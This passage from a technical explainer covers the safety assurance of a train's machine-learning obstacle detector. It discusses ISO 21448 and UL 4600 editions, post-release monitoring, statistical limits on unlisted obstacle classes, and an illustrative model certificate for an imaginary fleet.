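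A claim of conformity should name the edition of the standard. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is current, but ISO has marked it for revision. Work on the revision began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The second edition reached ISO's working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The latest edition of UL 4600 is the third, from 2023.

### Changes after release

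A limit on the missing mass covers only the operating conditions the developer sampled. If the trains later do 1% of their running on a new line, the limit rises from 0.006% to about 1%.

If people defined the classes, retraining the network does not invalidate the catalogue or the limit on its missing mass, because neither depends on the network. But the measured error rate, the robustness certificate and any evidence of independence no longer apply. If the classes came from the network, retraining changes them too, and the developer has to start again.

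New kinds of obstacle, such as delivery robots stranded on level crossings, can also appear on old lines. ISO 21448 requires developers to define a monitoring process before release and to reconsider the risk if they discover new hazards or if assumptions about traffic rules or the environment change. *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) lists similar checks for systems in use, including whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the third edition of UL 4600 added requirements for the safety case after an incident.

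After release, as before it, recordings that the system itself triggers will omit obstacles that all six channels miss. Automatic novelty detectors help, but they depend on the features the network has learned. According to the National Academies, a network learns only the features its training task requires, so a detector may miss a new object that differs in some other way.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, propose separate detectors for unfamiliar objects and for unfamiliar conditions such as fog. They define both as nearly absent from the training data, so an input stops being a corner case once developers add similar data. This definition helps track coverage, but adding one photograph of a delivery robot does not show that the network can recognise another delivery robot.

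People therefore need to review some recordings chosen at random. Suppose delivery robots make up 0.1% of obstacles, and reviewers check 1,000 random encounters a month. They will find the first robot after a month on average, and within three months with 95% probability. In those three months, a fleet of 1,000 trains that each encounter two obstacles a day will meet about 180 robots. Reviewing recordings limits how long a missing class goes unnoticed, but it can't improve how the detector handles the first robots it meets.

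Finding one unlisted obstacle does not contradict the limit of 0.006%, because at that rate about three are expected in 50,000 encounters. The chance of seven or more is only about 3%, so the developer should withdraw the claim no later than the seventh. The developer should still check immediately how the detector handles each new kind of obstacle.

### A model certificate

The certificate below is for an imaginary fleet of 70 trains. Each train would meet two obstacles a day, for a fleet total of about 51,000 a year. The certificate lists the detector's error rate separately and does not describe the catalogue as "95% complete". It assumes that assessors recognise every unlisted kind as new. If trials show that they recognise only 90%, the limit rises to 0.0067%.

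| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Partition | Obstacle catalogue, version 4, with 64 described classes, fixed on 1 September 2025. Assessors record "none of these" for any obstacle that does not meet every point of a description. |
| Sampling source | All lines served by the 70 trains, from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. Reviewers found the obstacles in complete recordings without using the detector. Each obstacle counts once. The team discarded no recordings. |
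| Sample size and result | 50,000 encounters, chosen at random from the year's total. None fell outside the catalogue. |
| Limit | Unlisted kinds together make up at most 0.006% of encounters on these lines. |
| Confidence | 95%. If unlisted kinds made up more than the limit, a sample of this size would include at least one of them with a probability of at least 95%. |
| Detector errors, reported separately | Detector version 2.1, trained on other data, missed 500 of the 50,000 obstacles. The 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 1.08%. This figure does not cover deliberately altered inputs. |
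| Expiry | The certificate expires on 30 September 2027. It expires earlier if the trains use a new line, if random monitoring stops, or if monitoring finds seven unlisted obstacles within 50,000 encounters. The detector's miss rate expires with any change to its software or cameras. |
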